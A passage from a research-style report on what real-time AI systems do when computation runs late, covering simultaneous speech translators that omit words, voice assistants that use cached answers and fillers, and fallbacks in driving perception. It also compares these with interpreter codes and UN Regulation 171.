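Assuming one translated word for each original word may also be optimistic. In *Word Order in English-Japanese Simultaneous Interpretation*, Doi, Ko and colleagues (2024) studied Japanese translations that followed the English order phrase by phrase to reduce waiting. These translations averaged 28.4 words per sentence, against 20.8 for the published subtitles of the same talks, largely because following the English order meant repeating phrases. A translator that starts before the sentence ends may therefore lose some of the time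 it saves, because it has more to say.

### Teaching a model to leave things out

Zhang and colleagues' translator can take four actions: cutting, dropping, condensing and substituting pronouns. It can drop only fillers, repetitions, false starts and self-corrections. When it condenses, it must preserve meaning and tone, including any politeness or speculation.

For each of two language pairs, Zhang and colleagues took 25,000 English sentences and their translations from MuST-C, a collection of TED talks, and had the language model GPT-4o retranslate the sentences using the four actions. They then trained an older translation model, mBART50, on three versions of the data: the original translations, the new ones, and a "salami" version that cut sentences into short segments and kept the source order. On English to Chinese, the model trained on the original translations had a BLEU score of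 21.3 and a lag of 2.65 seconds. The salami version scored 23.0 with almost the same lag, and the version with the four actions scored 24.3 with a lag of 2.44 seconds.

In a second experiment, they used a newer model, Qwen3-8B, without extra training and prompted it to choose an action at each step. Dropping and cutting together gave the best balance of quality and delay. The table compares this combination with the salami method.

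| Translation from English into | BLEU, salami | BLEU, drop and cut | Lag, salami | Lag, drop and cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 57.2 | 62.8 | 2.52 s | 2.12 s |
| German | 47.5 | 50.0 | 1.18 s | 1.18 s |
| Japanese | 50.2 | 55.3 | 2.96 s | 2.61 s |

This is good evidence that the actions improve translations, but it is little evidence of what happens when a translator falls behind. Cutting a sentence in two doesn't shorten it, and in the paper's German example it adds a new subject and verb. Dropping removes only words that carry no information, so it couldn't shorten the hypothetical lecture any further once the fillers were gone. The experiments also used written transcripts, and in the published prompt the model is given the complete sentence and told to simulate working word by word. The prompt doesn't include how late the translation currently is, so nothing in it would make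 the model condense more when the speaker speeds up.

Condensing could make up the rest, but it is also the riskiest action. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a speaker points out the number of text spans labeled as English, the number labeled as other borrowings, and how many were unique. The condensed Chinese version keeps the two kinds of span but drops the fact that the first two items are numbers. The German version keeps "how many" but merges the two counts into one. Zhang and colleagues present this as condensing without loss of meaning. The change is probably harmless when the figures are on a slide behind the speaker, but someone listening by phone wouldn't know there were two separate counts.

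### What human interpreters leave out

The human interpreters whose techniques Zhang and colleagues borrowed don't always choose well either. Doi and colleagues compared professional interpreters' Japanese versions of 476 TED talk sentences with the published subtitles. They first excluded 25 sentences the interpreters had not translated at all, perhaps for lack of time.

The researchers assumed that a version between 60 and 90 per cent of the subtitle's length might contain reasonable omissions, and that one below 60 per cent had probably lost some of the meaning. They found 43 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second unacceptable. They also looked for a pattern in what interpreters omit, such as particular parts of speech, but found none. They explain this by saying that interpreters judge from context what matters and sometimes get it wrong.

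One example is a sentence about the US Secret Service freezing a man's Swiss bank account. The interpreter kept the agency, the account, its owner and the 14.9 million dollars in it, but left out that the freeze had happened two months earlier. Most listeners would hardly miss the date, though it might matter to the account holder's lawyer.

These percentages apply only to interpreted sentences that came out noticeably short. Subtitles are also an imperfect standard, because they leave things out to fit on a screen. And a researcher comparing two texts will notice losses that a listener may not need to recover, since the listener has the rest of the talk to go on. Even so, the results suggest that condensing as professionals do would not be enough to make a machine safe.

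Machines that copy interpreters could also copy their mistakes. Doi and colleagues note that a test based on interpreters' output can lower a machine's score for correctly translating a phrase the interpreter skipped. Tuning a system to such a test would reward both good and bad omissions. Doi and colleagues also cite earlier researchers who proposed that machines copy only interpreters' habit of following the source order, because models have difficulty learning which phrases are less important.

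### The interpreter's duty to speak up

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics*, which sets standards for contract interpreters in federal courts, requires them to interpret everything without altering, omitting or adding anything. Interpreters who discover a mistake during the proceeding must correct it. If they have any reservation about their ability to do the job competently, they must tell the judicial authority immediately.

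State rules are similar. Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in Nevada* includes the same duty to report reservations at once. The commentary on South Carolina's *Rule 8. Assessing and Reporting Impediments to Performance* lists speech that is too fast to interpret adequately among the problems to report to the judge, along with noise and people talking over one another. The Municipal Association of South Carolina's *SC Court Interpreter Directory* (2025) says that summarizing or omitting "is not acceptable". Guidance from NLADA, the US association for legal aid lawyers and public defenders, advises interpreters to ask for a pause when a sentence is getting too long and to avoid giving a much shorter version.

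Interpreters who may not omit anything or fall too far behind can only get the speaker to slow down. In court, they can report the problem to the judge, who can tell a witness to slow down, but reporting it doesn't excuse an omission. Courts largely avoid the problem for witness testimony. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, interpreters work consecutively, speaking only after the witness has paused.

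Even the mildest of the actions Zhang and colleagues describe would break these rules. If a witness says "I saw him at nine, no, at ten", a translator that drops self-corrections reports only "ten". That is an improvement in a lecture, but in a trial the lawyers may want to ask about the hesitation.

The duty to report is easiest to apply to a machine where somebody can act on the report, as in a medical consultation or a police interview. Software can calculate its backlog continuously, whereas a human interpreter has to notice the strain while concentrating on something else. The software could therefore ask the speaker to pause before it leaves anything out, which would help the listener more than a notice afterward. The duty to speak up about unfamiliar terminology, which South Carolina's commentary also includes, is harder to apply because a model can mistranslate a technical term fluently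 and without any delay that would reveal the problem.

Human interpreters follow a different norm at conferences. The Administrative Office's guide says that, unlike court interpreters, they "often make necessary adjustments to the speech". A conference has no judge to tell, and a speaker addressing a thousand people may not want to slow down for the fifty using the translation. Announcing each cut aloud would also put the interpreter further behind. At 150 words a minute, a five-word notice takes two seconds, and the hypothetical lecturer says another six words in that time.

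A light or a line of text on a screen avoids that problem. Experimenters have tried marking doubtful words in captions, but when the software omits something, there is no word to mark. It would need a separate sign for missing content, such as an indicator that stays on while the software is condensing speech.

Software can switch on an indicator without interrupting the translation, while a conference interpreter who stops to explain an omission falls further behind. It therefore seems fair to expect software to disclose omissions even if human interpreters condense without saying so. A stronger objection is that the indicator would soon mean nothing to the audience if it came on for every missing "um". It would be more useful if it came on only when the translator started to cut content. In the hypothetical lecture, that happens once cutting fillers no longer covers the 30 words a minute.

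Casual conversation needs less disclosure, because two people sharing a translation app can see when the other looks confused and either can repeat a sentence. A prompt to pause may be all they want. In a live broadcast, nobody can slow the speaker down, so the system can only tell the audience that it is leaving things out. The broadcaster could also publish a complete translation afterward, when the time limit no longer applies.

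## How do voice and dialogue assistants respond when a full answer would be late?

A live translator can stay two or three seconds behind a lecturer without much harm, but in a conversation a silence that long makes people wonder whether they were heard. *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026) cites research finding an average gap of about 0.24 seconds between turns in spoken English. People give machines somewhat longer, and *PACE* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people liked a robot best when it responded after about one second.

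Many voice assistants take several seconds to give a useful answer. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) played 100 recorded requests, such as booking a flight, to six voice systems. The fastest, Gemini Live 3.1, took 4.25 seconds to reach the useful part of its answer, and it didn't respond to 22 of the requests. The slowest took 10.12 seconds. The booking tools were dummies that returned results instantly, so a real booking site would have added to these delays.

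Designers have three main ways to shorten or cover the wait. An assistant can reuse a stored answer or return a passage it has looked up. It can let a small model start speaking while a larger one works out the rest. Or it can say a short filler, such as "Let me see", while it computes the real answer. Only the first can be a fallback, because it replaces the full method with one that needs less computation. The other two keep the full method running and change what the user hears in the meantime.

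### A sales robot with three sources of answers

PACE runs on a humanoid robot that answers customers' questions in a car showroom, where a silent robot looks broken. It first compares the meaning of each question with those of earlier questions. If one is similar enough, PACE returns the cached answer almost at once. Otherwise it searches a store of reference material, and if a passage matches well enough, it returns the answer from that passage within 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. If neither search finds a close enough match, a large language model writes an answer, which typically begins after one to four seconds.

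How similar is "similar enough" depends on the load, which PACE expresses as a number from 0 to 1. The large model's recent delay before it starts answering makes up 70 per cent of this number, on a scale from one second to four. The rate at which requests arrive makes up the other 30 per cent, on a scale from zero to eight a second. The similarity a cached answer needs is then:

threshold = 0.98 − load × (0.98 − 0.90)

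Suppose a customer asks a question, and the closest stored question has a similarity of 0.93 to it. At a load of 0, the threshold is 0.98, so PACE rejects the stored answer, and the large model answers unless PACE finds a good passage. If the large model has been taking 3.4 seconds to start and 6.4 requests are arriving every second, each measure is 80 per cent of the way up its scale. The load is then 0.8, the threshold drops to 0.98 − 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.916, and PACE serves the stored answer. The switch happens at a load of 0.625, where the threshold is 0.93.

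The threshold for retrieved passages also falls, from 0.85 at no load to 0.73 at a load of 0.8. A customer in a busy period may therefore get an answer that PACE stored for someone else's slightly different question, when the same question in a quiet period would get a new answer.

Serving the 0.93 match is a fallback because PACE would have rejected it if the large model had been quicker. PACE serves a 0.99 match at any load, so that isn't a fallback, but the customer can't tell which kind of match they got.

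The load in this example is higher than any Huang and colleagues report from their tests. When they raised the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 32 and lowered it again, the average load did not exceed 0.094 at any stage. In a separate test with general questions, it reached 0.29, which gives a threshold of about 0.957, too high to accept the 0.93 match. PACE also fixes the threshold at 0.95 once traffic has been steady for ten minutes, so it would reject the 0.93 match during a long, steady rush but might accept it during a sudden one.

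### How much faster PACE is

Huang and colleagues sent 75,000 requests through PACE, variants of it and several simpler systems. The table shows the time within which 95 per cent of requests got the first words of a real answer, not counting fillers.

| System | 1 request at a time | 16 at once | 32 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 0.49 s | 0.53 s | 0.52 s |
| Large model with document search | 0.77 s | 1.02 s | 1.30 s |
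| The same, with a simple cache | 0.70 s | 0.64 s | 0.84 s |
| PACE with fixed thresholds | 0.87 s | 0.29 s | 0.33 s |
| PACE with thresholds that vary with load | 0.80 s | 0.41 s | 0.53 s |

The large model alone was fast, but it had no access to the reference material, and another language model gave its answers an average score of 2.84 out of 5. All the systems with document search scored between 4.65 and 4.81. PACE was much faster than ordinary document search under load with no measurable loss of quality, scoring 4.81 with fixed thresholds and 4.79 with varying ones.

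Varying the thresholds did not produce this gain. The fixed version, which the showroom already used, was faster at both 16 and 32 requests. Huang and colleagues argue for the varying version on the grounds that nobody has to retune it when conditions change. Since the load stayed low, the quality scores are also weak evidence of how good the answers would be at a load of 0.8.

### Old answers to time-sensitive questions

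A customer who asks "What discounts are available today?" uses the same words as yesterday's customer, so a similarity score can't show that the stored answer is out of date. Huang and colleagues tested this with 105 questions about prices, promotions and stock, changing the correct answers during the test. When PACE kept its stored answers indefinitely, 86 per cent of the answers it gave were stale.

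PACE uses a list of words that mark a question as time-sensitive. When a question contains one of them, PACE either stores the answer with an expiry time or doesn't store it.

| Rule for time-sensitive answers | Stale answers | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Keep indefinitely | 86.0% | 0.17 s |
| Keep for one hour (the default) | 55.4% | 0.25 s |
| Keep for 15 minutes | 30.0% | 0.36 s |
| Never store | 0% | 0.48 s |

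Never storing these answers kept them from going stale but added about 0.3 seconds of delay, which seems a worthwhile trade-off in a showroom. The default setting still left more than half of the answers stale.

These rates are high partly because the test questions came around the time of a price change. If changes come at random at an average rate r, and PACE keeps answers for at most time T, the chance that a cached answer is stale is at most 1 − e^(−rT). For a price that changes once a day on average and an answer that expires after an hour, that bound is 1 − e^(−1/24), or about 4 per cent. But promotions don't end at random, and customers may well ask about a discount most often on the day it ends, when a cached answer is most likely to be wrong.

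PACE also releases its cached answers in small chunks "that mimic streaming", the gradual appearance of text as a language model writes it. The reason may be technical, since software built to receive an answer in pieces can then handle every answer the same way. But the chunks also make the text look as if the robot is composing it for the customer, who might suspect a stored reply if it appeared all at once.

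### Letting a small model begin

An assistant can also start saying a sentence before the ending is ready. In RelayS2S (Mai and Liang, 2026), a small speech model drafts the first five words of a reply, which take about two seconds to say. Meanwhile, a larger model writes the rest, continuing from those words.

Mai and Liang tested this on 2,000 turns with recordings of real voices, using GPT-4.1 as the larger model. The average wait for the first five words fell from 748 to 269 milliseconds, not counting the time taken to detect that the user had finished and to produce the sound. The share of poor responses rose only from 9.8 to 10.9 per cent, compared with 56 per cent when the small model wrote the whole reply.

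Before the system speaks the five words, a third component estimates whether they suit the conversation. If they don't, the system discards them and waits for the larger model to write the whole reply. It did this in 8.1 per cent of turns with synthetic voices and 29.3 per cent with real ones. Mai and Liang call this a fallback, but the system switches to the slower and better method when the quick one looks unreliable, which is the opposite of what Bing does under load.

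A longer pause from RelayS2S is a mild warning that the answer may be wrong, although users have no particular reason to know this. The pause is longer when the system discards the opening of its reply. On real-voice turns where it did so, 20.1 per cent of its replies were poor, compared with 7.1 per cent on the other turns. The turns with discarded openings were harder to begin with, often because the speech was unclear or contained rare names.

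Of the openings the system spoke, 5.4 per cent made no sense in context. The larger model has instructions to correct such mistakes aloud, with a phrase such as "wait, I mean", and it produced an acceptable reply in 63.2 per cent of these cases. In the rest, about 2 per cent of all turns with a spoken opening, the full reply was bad too. Mai and Liang advise against using the system for medical, legal or mental health conversations without further safeguards, because the user may hear a mistake before the correction.

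*Thinking While Speaking* (Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes ConvFill, a system in which the user hears only a small model, the Talker, which runs on a laptop. A large model, the Reasoner, sends the Talker facts in short phrases. Whenever the Talker has nothing left to say and no new facts have arrived, it improvises a remark that fits the conversation. In live use, the Talker's first sentence was ready after 0.5 to 1 second on average, depending on the task, while the Reasoner took 2.9 to 7.2 seconds.

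Improvised remarks can turn out to be wrong. Srinivas and colleagues had a language classifier compare the remarks with the facts that arrived later. On a set of difficult factual questions, between 2.8 and 10.8 per cent of the remarks contradicted those facts, depending on which Talker they used. Larger Talkers were not consistently better at avoiding contradictions. The Talker also speaks before the Reasoner's safeguards take effect, so a user who asks for something dangerous could hear a helpful-sounding start followed by a refusal.

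### Fillers that avoid saying anything

The safest filler contains no facts. PACE has a small model write its fillers and instructs it to leave out facts and phrases such as "let me check". A filter then rejects any filler that is longer than 30 characters or announces a search. PACE skips the filler if it answered more than 70 per cent of the last 32 questions from the cache or a retrieved passage, since the answer would probably arrive before the filler.

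Huang and colleagues also measured how often a filler contradicted the answer after it on a fact. In a version of PACE that waited a fixed 0.9 seconds for its fillers, this happened in one of the 39 turns they judged (2.6 per cent). They found no contradictions in the full system, but only nine turns with a filler were available to judge. Nine turns without a contradiction would not be surprising even if the true rate were one in four.

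A remark that states no facts can still fit the conversation badly. Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira (2026), in *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation*, tested a robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. With no filler, it responded 2.45 seconds after a visitor stopped speaking. A fixed filler such as "I see" cut this to 0.94 seconds. In a third version, a language model wrote a short remark to suit the request, often starting before the visitor had finished. The robot then responded after 1.15 seconds, and the pause between the remark and the real answer was 0.43 seconds, compared with 0.74 for the fixed filler.

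These remarks could be no longer than ten Japanese characters and could not contain new information or suggestions. Even so, 20 of the 251 broke the dialogue, including ten fragments and eight vague questions. When a visitor asked "Where is UNIQLO?", the robot replied "Are you looking for something?" The researchers looked for breakdowns only in this version, so they can't say whether "I see" would have done better, though it probably would have ignored the question less obviously.

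### Thinking aloud

Models that reason at length before they answer leave a silence too long for one filler to cover. Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, had a small model make short progress remarks based on the question and the main model's reasoning so far. On spoken mathematics problems, this cut the silence from 12.82 seconds to 0.36. Accuracy was 87.6 per cent, compared with 88.5 per cent for a version that reasoned in silence.

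A version trained to answer directly, without reasoning, scored only 74.5 per cent. Such a model would be an obvious fallback for an assistant that couldn't leave a user waiting for 13 seconds. Thinking aloud makes that fallback unnecessary because it keeps the listener engaged while the more accurate method finishes. But it delays the answer by 4.34 seconds on average, because the assistant finishes its current remark before giving the result.

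The main model takes into account everything the assistant has already said when it writes the final answer. This is meant to prevent contradictions, but it could also preserve a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a boat takes on two liters of water for every ten feet rowed, covers twenty feet in 16 seconds, and is 64 seconds from shore. The assistant says aloud that the 64 must be a distance in feet, which would mean the boat takes on 12.8 liters before reaching shore instead of the correct 16. The user hears the mistake and corrects it, which wouldn't be possible if the assistant had only said a generic "Let me think." Ao and colleagues present this as a possible future use, because their system can't yet be interrupted.

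### What users think of fillers

Researchers disagree about how to calculate perceived delay. *PACE* counts the time until the filler or the answer starts, whichever comes first. *Shaping Opinion* (2026) subtracts the length of the filler from the computing time, so a 930-millisecond filler reduces a 1,044-millisecond delay to 114 milliseconds. If an answer takes four seconds and a one-second filler starts after 0.4 seconds, the perceived delay is 0.4 seconds by the first method and 3 seconds by the second. Neither method is based on users' reports of how long the wait felt. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and have planned a study with 40 people.

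Srinivas and colleagues had 18 people talk to ConvFill, which uses fillers, and to a large model without them. Participants rated ConvFill better for speed (4.24 out of 5 against 3.46) but worse for naturalness (3.83 against 4.41), and satisfaction was almost identical. On database lookup tasks, 12 of the 18 ranked ConvFill first. The preference was weaker when the assistant had to search an email inbox, which took longer and produced more fillers, possibly because constant chatter becomes more annoying than silence.

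Arora and colleagues also had 18 people talk to a virtual-reality character that replied after a delay of about two seconds. During the delay, the character said a random filler, made a thinking gesture such as tapping its fingers, had a loading symbol above its head, or did nothing. When asked whether the feedback made the wait feel shorter, participants gave gestures a median of 4 out of 5, fillers 3 and the loading symbol 2. They also found the character less humanlike with the symbol than with gestures. Arora and colleagues advise designers to "Hide the System, Reveal the Character" when delays are under three or four seconds.

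That advice conflicts with having assistants disclose what they are doing. But the study measured how lifelike a fictional childhood friend seemed to the participants chatting with it, and a customer asking about a car loan may care less about whether the assistant seems lifelike. The symbol also showed only that the system was busy, so the experiment didn't test a notice that an answer was approximate.

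Larger and more realistic studies have less clear results. In a 2021 experiment by Boukaram and colleagues with 360 participants, as summarized by Arora and colleagues, fillers that suited the context made the assistant seem faster than a loading symbol did, but not necessarily more likeable. In the shopping mall, Okafuji and colleagues found no significant differences in visitors' ratings with and without fillers, although a study with 30 questionnaires per version could easily miss a modest effect. In Ao and colleagues' comparison, judges preferred thinking aloud to silence in 85.3 per cent of cases, but a silence of many seconds is a weak baseline.

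Together, the studies suggest that fillers often make an assistant seem faster but don't always make people like it more. They measured impressions of speed and naturalness, but did not test whether people would feel misled if they knew what the assistant was doing during the filler.

### When the words are false

"Let me check" is true if a check is under way or about to start. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the voice model Ultravox used a filler, typically "Let me check on that", in 88 per cent of its responses before it had called any tool. It began speaking after 3.88 seconds on average and made its first call after 6.01. The phrase was true as long as a check followed, but waiting until after the filler to call the tool delayed the answer. Ultravox also interrupted users in nearly half of its turns.

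Srinivas and colleagues suggest that, before a long wait, ConvFill could say "Let me take a moment to check your inbox" and then stay quiet. This would fill time and honestly explain the delay, since the Reasoner really would be searching the inbox. It would also add almost no delay for the user, because the assistant is still computing and would otherwise be silent. A live translator, by contrast, falls further behind when it announces an omission.

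An assistant that says "hmm" isn't claiming anything that could be false, but it would still be pretending to think if it already had its answer. PACE avoids this by canceling the filler when it finds a cached answer.

A wrong guess by a small model is a false statement, even if the system had no better information. When RelayS2S says "wait, I mean", it at least corrects the error within seconds, and to the same person who heard it. An unacknowledged contradiction is worse, because the user has to work out which half of the reply to believe and, under time pressure, may remember only the first half.

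If a cached answer is still correct, the customer gets accurate information, even if the simulated streaming gives a misleading impression of how the robot produced it. If the discount ended an hour ago, the answer is false, and the customer is less likely to question it because it looks new. An answer's age matters when the question is about today's price, but hardly matters when it is about how to adjust a seat. A cache that deletes answers after an hour has to track their age, so PACE could add "as of 10:15 this morning" to a price.

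Giving a time wouldn't help with the 0.93 match, because the answer may be up to date but belong to a different question. PACE could instead state which question it is answering. If a reply began "For the gasoline model", a customer who had asked about the hybrid would quickly notice the mismatch.

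## What do driving aids do when a computation is late, and what must they tell the driver?

A voice assistant can fill a delay with a few words, but a car keeps moving while its software computes. At 108 kilometers an hour, it travels 3 meters in 100 milliseconds. Deadlines in driving are therefore often hard, meaning that a late result can do damage.

### From camera to brake

*Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava, 2026) describes a typical emergency braking system. A camera takes pictures, called frames, at a fixed rate, and a neural network checks each one for obstacles. If it keeps finding an obstacle in the car's path over several frames, the software signals the brakes. Waiting for several frames makes a false alarm less likely but delays braking. At ten frames a second, the third frame comes 200 milliseconds after the first.

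Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the distance a car needs to stop:

stopping distance = v²/(2a) + vL

Here v is the car's speed, a is its deceleration, and L is the latency from camera to brakes. A car traveling at 30 meters per second that decelerates at 8 meters per second squared needs 56.25 meters to stop once the brakes act, plus 3 meters for every 100 milliseconds of latency.

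Sharma and colleagues rearrange this to get the time the software can take before a collision becomes unavoidable, which is d/v − v/(2a) for an obstacle at distance d. Suppose the software decides to brake based on a frame that shows a stopped car 60 meters ahead. It then has 60/30 − 30/16 = 0.125 seconds. If the brakes act after 100 milliseconds, the car stops 75 centimeters short, but if they act after 300, it hits the other car at about 33 kilometers an hour.

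A low average delay doesn't rule out late results. At ten frames a second, software that usually takes 60 milliseconds but needs 300 for one frame in a thousand will be that slow 36 times an hour. Sharma and colleagues point out that a system can pass a check based on average delays and still be unsafe in some driving conditions. Designing for the slowest case may force engineers to use a less accurate network all the time, whereas a fallback lets them keep the better network for nearly every frame.

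Results also keep aging after they arrive, because the car relies on each one until the next is ready. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* that the time since the camera took the picture can therefore reach twice the computing time. If computing takes 100 milliseconds, the car may be acting on information from 6 meters back. To compensate, they predict where each object will have moved by the time the car uses the result. On a computer small enough for a car, this brought accuracy to about 80 per cent of what the system achieved when delay was ignored.

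### Ways to meet the deadline

How long the software can take depends on the situation. If the car in the example slows to 25 meters a second, the time available rises from 0.125 to 0.84 seconds. D3, a system that Gog, Kalra and colleagues presented in 2022, introduced deadlines that change in this way. According to Weng and Yun, D3 reduced collisions by managing the deadlines of all the driving software centrally and adjusting which programs run and how thoroughly. But it keeps several perception networks in memory, often too many for a small computer.

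Software that is running late has several options:

- It can shrink the image. A convolutional network's work grows with the number of pixels, so cutting height and width to three-quarters removes about 44 per cent of it. Small objects become harder to see.
- It can take an answer from an early layer of the network instead of the last one, known as an early exit. This turns the network into an anytime algorithm.
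- It can process the regions that matter most for safety and skip the rest, at the risk of missing something there.
- It can reuse the last result, which won't include anything that has just appeared.
- It can hand over to the driver, who may not be paying attention.

Weng and Yun tested the first option in a driving simulator, with 12 runs for each setting. Shrinking the image to three-quarters made their network run more red lights, because traffic lights are small, but hardly affected its lane-keeping. Delay was more dangerous. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, at most a quarter of the runs had a collision. At 200 milliseconds, at least 83 per cent did, and almost none reached their destination.

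They then had the network use small images by default and full-sized ones near traffic lights. They imposed the delays in the table.

| Images | Delay | Runs with a collision | Red lights run, all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 ms | 2 | 42 |
| Switching | 50 or 100 ms | 0 | 15 |
| Full-sized | 100 ms | 1 | 14 |
| Small | 100 ms | 3 | 43 |
| Switching | 100 or 150 ms | 0 | 17 |
| Full-sized | 150 ms | 7 | 18 |

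The drop in red-light violations is large. The collision figures are weaker evidence, since a car that collided in one run in five would still complete 12 runs without a collision about 7 per cent of the time. The car's location triggers this switching, so it isn't a fallback either. If an overloaded computer triggered it instead, the car might switch to small images just as it reached a traffic light.

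A method that uses less computation doesn't always lead to a worse decision. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector on low- and high-resolution images and passed the results to programs that control a car. In one braking test, the resolution affected the score for the program's decision on only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across all their tests, high resolution led to the worse decision in 34 to 62 per cent of the cases where resolution mattered. In one case, the detector missed a bus in the low-resolution image. It found the bus in the high-resolution image but misjudged its position, which made the car brake hard even though the bus wasn't in its way.

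Cong and Luong scored single decisions, not whole drives, and left out the effects of delay. Even so, their results suggest that a one-frame fallback usually isn't material, because the car would have done the same without it.

### FALCON and the stale flag

*FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) describes software that reuses its last result when a computation is late. The software turns images from six cameras into a three-dimensional map of the occupied space around a car. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task, and its main computations take a fixed number of steps whatever the images show.

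Graphics processors are fast on average, but their timing varies more than an FPGA's. In runs of 100,000 frames with a standard image-recognition network, the slowest frame on the FPGA took no more than 1.5 times as long as the median. The ratio reached 4.4 on an Nvidia computer built for vehicles and robots, and 23.6 on the worst data-center processor. The comparison probably favors the FPGA because it had no other work to do, while the data-center processors were in shared clusters.

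The operating system can still delay a frame on the FPGA board, so FALCON also has a watchdog timer that checks whether the new map is ready. If it isn't ready after 100 milliseconds, the watchdog publishes the previous map, shifted to allow for the car's movement, and marks it as stale. This map still shows obstacles that were already detected, but it omits a pedestrian who first appears in the late frame.

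Que and colleagues tested the watchdog on 300,000 frames in three runs. Every frame produced an output, at most 10.2 milliseconds after the deadline. The watchdog is a program that takes a moment to start running, and a hardware timer would remove most of the delay past the deadline. In separate runs without the watchdog, 0.07 per cent of frames were late, or about 25 an hour at ten frames a second, and the slowest took 169 milliseconds.

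However, these were proxy frames, in which the board ran the image-recognition network six times on a fixed input, typically taking 95.5 milliseconds. The full mapping software needs about 1.3 seconds per frame. With a 100-millisecond deadline, a watchdog could still guarantee that a map arrives on time, but about 12 of every 13 maps would be stale.

Que and colleagues also used recorded drives to measure how maps become less accurate as they age. A new map correctly labeled 14.8 per cent of the space that pedestrians occupied. This fell to 11.6 per cent for a map half a second old and 8.1 per cent for one a second old. They acknowledge that even the first figure is far too low for a braking system.

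If 0.088 per cent of frames are late, as in one of the runs, and each loses 3.2 percentage points, the average loss is only about 0.003 points. This assumes that late frames are no more common when the road is busy. The average also doesn't show that nearly all the harm would fall on the rare person who steps into the road during a late frame.

### What the planner can use and the driver can't

The stale flag is meant for the planner, the next software component, which plans steering and braking. The planner can respond within milliseconds, for example by postponing a lane change until a new map arrives. Que and colleagues have not yet tested this, or anything else about FALCON, in a moving car. The flag would be more useful if it included the map's age, because the planner could then leave 3 meters of extra room at highway speed for every 100 milliseconds of age.

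A driver can't act on the same information, so the system doesn't report the fallback to the driver, and it shouldn't. People typically need a second or so to react to an unexpected signal, and by then a working system running at ten frames a second would have produced about ten more maps. A warning light for each of the 25 late frames would come on every two or three minutes, always after the problem had passed, and drivers would soon ignore it as they do false alarms.

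A lasting loss of capability is different. If the computer overheats and has to use small images for the rest of the trip, the car would probably miss more red lights, judging by Weng and Yun's results. A driver who knew this could watch the lights more carefully, slow down or turn the system off. Researchers have used driving simulators to test whether drivers respond well to such warnings.

Many short fallbacks can also add up to a lasting problem. When Que and colleagues started a run straight after other work on the same board, 0.671 per cent of frames were late, nearly ten times the usual share. At that rate, about 240 frames would be late every hour. The increase might justify a warning even though no single late frame would, so the software needs to track how often fallbacks happen and how long they last.

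### What UN Regulation No. 171 requires

Many countries approve new vehicle models under shared United Nations rules. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed together for long stretches while the driver remains responsible and must keep watching the road. The original version took effect in September 2024. Cars with these systems must also have automatic emergency braking, which has its own regulations.

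The system must inform the driver whether it is active or on stand-by, what maneuver it is carrying out or has planned, and whether the driver needs to act. It must also inform the driver about failures and about system boundaries, the regulation's term for the limits within which the manufacturer designed the system to work. The table shows the main rules for system boundaries and failures.

| What the system detects | What it must do | Signal | Timing |
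|---|---|---|---|
| It is approaching a limit | Inform the driver | Visual, sound or touch, as appropriate | With "appropriate lead time" |
| It has exceeded a limit | Go to stand-by, end its help in a controllable way and notify the driver | Visual, sound or touch, as appropriate | "Immediately" |
| A failure makes some features unsafe | End those features safely and show which remain or are missing | At least visual | "Timely" |
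| A failure affects the whole system | End its help safely, switch off and show a failure warning | At least visual | "Timely" |

All messages must be unambiguous, and the most urgent take priority. Some situations call for two kinds of signal at once. For example, if a car reaches a limit and starts to drift over a lane marking, the system must keep helping as far as it can and give a visual warning along with either a sound or a vibration.

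The regulation sets deadlines for warning inattentive drivers, but not for warning them about the system's own limits and failures. If a driver looks away from the road at more than 10 kilometers an hour, the system must tell them to look back within five seconds, and more insistently within another three.

Manufacturers must also give customers free, understandable information about what the system can and can't do, and must not mislead them about it. This standing notice is in addition to the live signals.

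The approval authority learns more than the driver does. If certain faults put a system into a partial mode, the manufacturer must tell the authority what those faults are and how much the system can still do. Manufacturers must also report at least once a year how often their systems switched themselves off because of failures or exceeded limits.

These are the rules in the original text, and amendments have since widened what the systems may do. A United Nations notice (2025) made the first series of amendments binding from September 26, 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, the series is meant to allow maneuvers that the system starts itself and systems that do not ask the driver to hold the wheel.

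A UN committee adopted a second series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The road-safety group ETSC had warned about it in January. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) says that cars will be able to overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere.

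Delegates from China and Norway asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records the reply that each series added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems. A driver whose hands are off the wheel will probably take longer to step in, so warnings about a lasting loss of capability need to come earlier.

The rules on limits may change too. A draft supplement to the original version would amend the clause on detecting limits, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Delegates sent the draft to a vote in November 2026.

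### Whether a temporary loss of quality counts

The original regulation doesn't mention late computations, so its requirements for them depend on whether they count as failures or exceeded limits. It defines a failure as the end of an intended behavior because of an abnormal condition in the hardware or software. A single late frame that a watchdog handles as planned hardly fits that definition. The regulation also requires manufacturers to prevent rapid switching between active and stand-by, which would happen if every late frame counted as an exceeded limit.

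Overheating is an abnormal condition for the computer. If it stops the system from recognizing pedestrians at the intended distance, that looks like a failure affecting safe operation, and the driver must get at least a visual signal. If heavy traffic overloads a computer that is working properly, there may be no fault, and the question is then whether the car has exceeded a limit.

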